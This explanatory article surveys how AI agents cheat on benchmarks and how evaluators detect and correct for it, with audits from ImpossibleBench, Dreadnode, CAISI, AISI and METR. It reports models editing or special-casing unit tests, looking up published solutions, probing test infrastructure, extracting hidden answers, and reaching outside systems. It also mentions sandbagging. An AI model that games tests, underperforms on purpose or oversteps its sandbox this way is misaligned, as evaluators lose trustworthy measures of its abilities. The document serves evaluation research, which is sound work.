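An agent that takes no action should fail every test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scored 38 percent on the airline tasks and 6 percent on the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

The grader compares the customer database with the expected result and, on some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text. If a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes, as does one that checks the ticket and refuses the refund. Out of every 100 airline tasks, a baseline that scores 50 may therefore have passed as few as 12 that required it to do anything. The developer can drop the affected tests or change the grader to also look for evidence that the agent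 checked the ticket.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a slightly lower figure for the retail tasks, with an empty run passing 5 of 115, or 4.3 percent. The difference is about two tasks and may come from different versions of the benchmark. The researchers also took a saved run that had passed, made one database entry wrong, and gave the run to the grader, which correctly scored it 0. The grader also gave a 0 to a run with a wrong answer in the reply.

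Grading a damaged copy of a saved run catches a fault that the do-nothing agent can miss. Suppose a grader crashes on something in the new checkpoint's output and records each crash as a pass. The do-nothing agent produces no such output, so it would score 0 and the grader would appear to work. A damaged copy of the checkpoint's work would still pass, which would expose the fault. Neither check requires a new run of the model.

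### Fresh and reworded tests

Even if the grader works and the transcripts look clean, the checkpoint may have learned the answers in training. A remembered solution can look like a quick, correct one. The developer can test for this by writing new tests of the same kind and comparing the scores.

Suppose the checkpoint has memorized a share g of the old tests and passes the rest at its ordinary rate, p. Its score on the old tests is then

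old score = g + (1 − g)p

and its score on the fresh tests is an estimate of p. Solving for g gives

g = (old score − p)/(1 − p)

A checkpoint that scores 95 percent on the old tests and 60 percent on the fresh ones would have memorized about 88 percent of the old tests. This estimate is too high if the fresh tests are harder, which the baseline can be used to check. If the baseline scores 50 percent on the old tests and 45 percent on the fresh ones, the fresh tests are about 0.2 logits harder. Without memorization, the checkpoint would then score about 65 percent on the old tests, which lowers the estimate of the memorized share to 86 percent. This correction works only if the baseline has not seen the old tests, so the best control is a model whose training ended before they came out.

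Small amounts of contamination are hard to measure. For a checkpoint that passes about 60 percent of tests, each set would need more than 700 tests for a 5-point gap to reach the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Rewording old tests takes less work than writing new ones, but a model that has memorized how to solve the original may still have an advantage on the reworded version.

A gap between scores on old and fresh tests can come from how the old tests were chosen, as well as from contamination. In Schröder's experiment, the gap came largely from choosing old questions that the original model had failed. A developer should check for this before blaming the training data.

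Another control is to test whether a model remembers the benchmark better than similar material. In a 2026 conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Heiner said that the vendor Surge had compared models' memory of benchmark tasks with their memory of other content from the same software projects. The comparison is sensible because a coding model will have seen many public projects even if it has not seen the benchmark. Heiner said Surge found contamination, but this claim is harder to assess without the figures.

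### Closing outside access

A model can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this leakage. At the mildest level, a search returns pages that name the benchmark. At the next, a page gives context about the question that narrows down the possible answers. At the most serious level, the page contains the answer, so the model can copy it.

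To measure the effect, the developer can run both checkpoints with and without internet access. Suppose the baseline scores 50 with access and 46 without, while the new checkpoint scores 75 and 52. The gain is 25 points with access and 6 without, so 19 of the 25 points depend on access. Some of those points may be legitimate, since a model can use the internet to read documentation, as a human programmer would. The developer should be able to tell how much of the gain came from copied answers by reading the transcripts of the tests that the new checkpoint passed only with access.

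CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment by Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites Han and co-authors, who found that search agents located the official answers online for about 3 percent of questions. If both figures come from the same experiment, the 15 percent drop probably applies only to the affected questions, because losing 3 percent of the answers would lower most overall scores by much less.

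Blocking internet access can disrupt tests. Poolside's block on GitHub interfered with the programs that set up and graded the tasks, and some tasks can't be done offline. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but lets models install software packages and visit approved sites during cyber tests. CAISI had previously run SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and it learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it without.

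An offline model may still have access to the answer. CAISI discovered that agents attempting Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had found a solution in a configuration file accidentally left accessible.

### Tasks that no honest attempt can pass

Another way to detect cheating is to include tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks from two coding benchmarks by changing the unit tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in the other they added a check that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the written instructions, to leave the unit tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that complied would score 0.

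The researchers made 349 impossible tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They checked these tasks by running both the original repair and an empty one, and discarded any task that either repair could pass. They also made 103 impossible tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, but had no reference solutions for checking them the same way.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54 percent of those with conflicting checks. It passed 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench puzzles with one changed value. Some models altered the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected result.

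The conditions of the test had a large effect on cheating. The table gives results for the tasks with conflicting checks.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
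| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models | SWE-bench | 38% | 33% |

Hiding the unit tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks, which were possible to solve. Letting models read the unit tests but not change them preserved their honest performance, though they could still write code to suit the tests.

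A cheating rate on impossible tasks is not the share of ordinary passes that came from cheating, because an honest solution is usually available on an ordinary task. As a simple model, suppose that a checkpoint honestly solves a share s of ordinary tests and cheats successfully on a share c of the rest. Its pass rate is then

pass rate = s + (1 − s)c

With s at 60 percent and c at 54 percent, the pass rate would be about 82 percent. The formula assumes the model cheats only after honest work fails. If it cheats on tests it could have solved, its honest ability is higher than the formula suggests.

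AISI once accidentally made a task impossible by misconfiguring a cyber test. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. Deliberately impossible tasks therefore need the same isolation as any other test, and perhaps more.

Tests for cheating can also use solvable tasks. *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents chances to cheat in ten kinds of work, including mathematical research and coding. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports overall cheating rates from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok. These rates are averages of ten categories with different scoring rules, although IT Brew calls them probabilities. In software engineering, for instance, a task counts as cheating if the agent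 cheated in any recorded attempt. The researchers caution that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

### Audits of how often models cheat

The Berkeley exploits showed how far deliberate cheating can raise a score. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested how often models cheat in ordinary runs by giving 22 models the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench. In each challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a simulated system to find a secret string, called the flag. The models could search the web, where people have published solutions to many of the challenges.

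Every model attempted each challenge three times, with different instructions each time. The first set did not mention cheating. The second told the model not to look for the flag or a solution online or in the testing system. The third listed the forbidden actions and warned that they would mean automatic failure.

A language model read each transcript for signs of cheating, and a separate program searched for suspicious commands. The language model then reconsidered any case that only the program had flagged, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers excluded one model's results under the second set of instructions because that model had mostly stopped without trying. This left 1,495 transcripts.

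They distinguish the pass rate from the solve rate, which counts only passes without any sign of cheating.

| Instructions | Pass rate | Solve rate | Share of passes with signs of cheating | Share of all attempts with signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Rule against cheating | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| List of forbidden actions and a warning | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

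When no rule prohibited cheating, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges but solved only two of them without cheating.

The solve rate understated what some models could do. When Kouremetis and colleagues added the rule, GPT-5.4 solved nine challenges cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 19 challenges without the rule, only eight of them cleanly, and solved 20 cleanly with it. It had evidently looked up solutions to challenges that it could solve on its own. A pass with signs of cheating therefore doesn't show whether the model could have solved the challenge itself, and counting it as a failure can be as misleading as counting it as a success.

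The figures for single models are imprecise because each model attempted each challenge only once under each set of instructions. The researchers estimate that chance can make two runs of the same model differ by about four challenges. In a blog post about the study, Kouremetis says the instructions backfired on four models. The full paper treats such increases as noise, which is the safer reading.

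The instructions also changed how models cheated. Attempts that involved searching the web for solutions fell from 161 under the first set of instructions to 25 under the third, while attempts that involved probing the testing system rose from 15 to 20. This shift happened partly because the heaviest web searchers stopped cheating, but seven models that had not probed the system when given no rule did so under the strictest rule.

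### Why other estimates are lower

Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in a 2025 summary of CAISI's work, report that 0.3 percent of all runs succeeded because of cheating. The Dreadnode figure without a rule, counted the same way, is 15.4 percent. The Meerkat study that Kouremetis and colleagues cite found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 percent, compared with 37.1 percent of successful runs in the Dreadnode study.

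Even with matching denominators, the Dreadnode rates are about 50 times CAISI's and 11 times Meerkat's, partly because the methods differed. CAISI tested older models, and among those it ran on Cybench, it found only o3 and GPT-5 succeeding with published solutions. Dreadnode gave its agents web search tools and counted a suspicious search as cheating even if the search found nothing useful, so some of its "cheated" passes may have been honest solutions. The instructions also matter. With the strictest warning, 5.9 percent of Dreadnode's passes showed signs of cheating, not far from Meerkat's 3.4 percent.

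CAISI's figure is a lower bound and excludes failed attempts, which were much more common. For example, every model in its Cybench data tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the challenge, but no guess succeeded. Models succeeded by cheating in 0.1 to 0.2 percent of runs on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the kind of cheating, but in 4.8 percent of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about known software vulnerabilities.

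AISI's rates are in between. It tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on its own cyber tasks and used a language model to look for attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8 percent of runs to 14.1 percent, the rate for GPT-5.4. The true rates could be higher, and these figures don't show how much cheating raised any score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge none of those results include a successful cheat.

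Shetty and Jain (2025) found that a model gamed the task in up to 30 percent of its attempts on GSO, a coding benchmark about making software run faster, in ways the benchmark's correctness tests missed. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Datacurve, which found that Claude Opus used the project's later history in 18 to 25 percent of its passes on SWE-Bench Pro, the same leak that Poolside found.

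The studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship. A developer can't assume that the next checkpoint will cheat as often as the last, especially after a change in training.

These audits cast doubt on scores that developers report without an audit. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100 percent on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated, but did not report an audit for cheating. In the Dreadnode study, the same model, run without a rule, passed 20 of the 23 challenges (87 percent) but solved 15 (65 percent) cleanly. The two tests used different scaffolds and selections of tasks, so this does not show that Anthropic's figure was inflated.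 An audit of Anthropic's own transcripts could settle whether it was.

### False alarms and unclear rules

Reviewers sometimes miss cheating and sometimes flag honest work. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as reviewers on transcripts known to contain cheating. The reviewers caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on the LiveCodeBench puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. The reviewers missed some cases because the model under review gave a plausible excuse, such as compatibility with older software.

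False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of cheated passes and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest ones. If 30 of 1,000 passes involved cheating, the reviewer would flag about 18 of them and 19 honest passes, so about half of the flagged passes would be honest. If 370 involved cheating, it would flag 222 of them and only 13 honest passes.

A developer who knows both error rates can correct the total:

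true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate)/(detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the same reviewer flags 10 percent of passes, that implies about 14 percent involved cheating. Impossible tasks supply known cases of cheating, which can be used to measure the detection rate. To measure the false alarm rate, people have to read a sample of flagged passes from ordinary tests. When Zhong and colleagues did this, most of the flagged passes were real cheating.

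CAISI found that its reviewers often mistook unusual but legitimate solutions to hacking challenges for cheating. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Clearer rules in the models' instructions also reduced false alarms.

Some disagreements are about how to define cheating. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the measurement, even if the model broke no explicit rule. By that standard, a model in the Dreadnode study that looked up a solution cheated even when its instructions didn't forbid it. Only the results from tests with a rule show whether a model disobeys instructions, and the rates there are much lower.

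CAISI's own rules had been unclear. It hadn't told models not to look up published Cybench solutions. For CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any additional information, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. It also hadn't said that models must use the specified vulnerability, and several passed by overloading the target server instead. CAISI has since rewritten these rules.

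Even clear rules leave borderline cases. On one Terminal-Bench task, Poolside's agent found a published program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues did not dismiss this as cheating, because adapting known solutions is a normal part of programming. A developer can record such cases separately and report the solve rate with and without them.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a result

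METR (2026) had to decide how to count cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
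|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, the choice of method changes the estimate as much as a year and a half of progress would.

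Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond others. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

According to Newsroom America, METR published an update in November 2026 that adds much longer tasks. These tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but the results will still depend on how it counts cheating.

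Reporting pass and solve rates side by side shows the same uncertainty for a suite of tests. Suppose the baseline passes 100 of 200 tests, 96 of them cleanly, and a new checkpoint passes 150, 105 of them cleanly. The pass rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, but the solve rate, which counts only clean passes, rises from 48 to 52.5 percent. The developer can narrow this range by closing the loophole the new checkpoint used and rerunning the 45 doubtful tests. If the checkpoint then passes 20 of them cleanly, its score is 62.5 percent.

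### Inflated scores below 100

A rule that flags only perfect scores would have missed nearly all of this cheating. In the Dreadnode study, 20 of the 22 models had at least one pass with signs of cheating when their instructions did not mention cheating. Those 20 models had pass rates from 9 to 87 percent, and 16 of them scored 61 percent or less. Cheating had inflated GPT-5.4's score the most, but its pass rate was only 43 percent. Poolside's suspicious result was about 64 percent.

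Such a rule would also miss a model that deliberately scores lower than it could, which is called sandbagging. The testing organization Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for this behaviour, according to Forkast.

Reading a few transcripts from every checkpoint, whatever its score, is a better safeguard. At the cheating rate Kouremetis and colleagues found without a rule, a random sample of ten passes would include at least one suspicious case 99 percent of the time. At Meerkat's rate of 3.4 percent, it would include one only 29 percent of the time, and the developer would have to read about 90 passes for a 95 percent chance of finding one.
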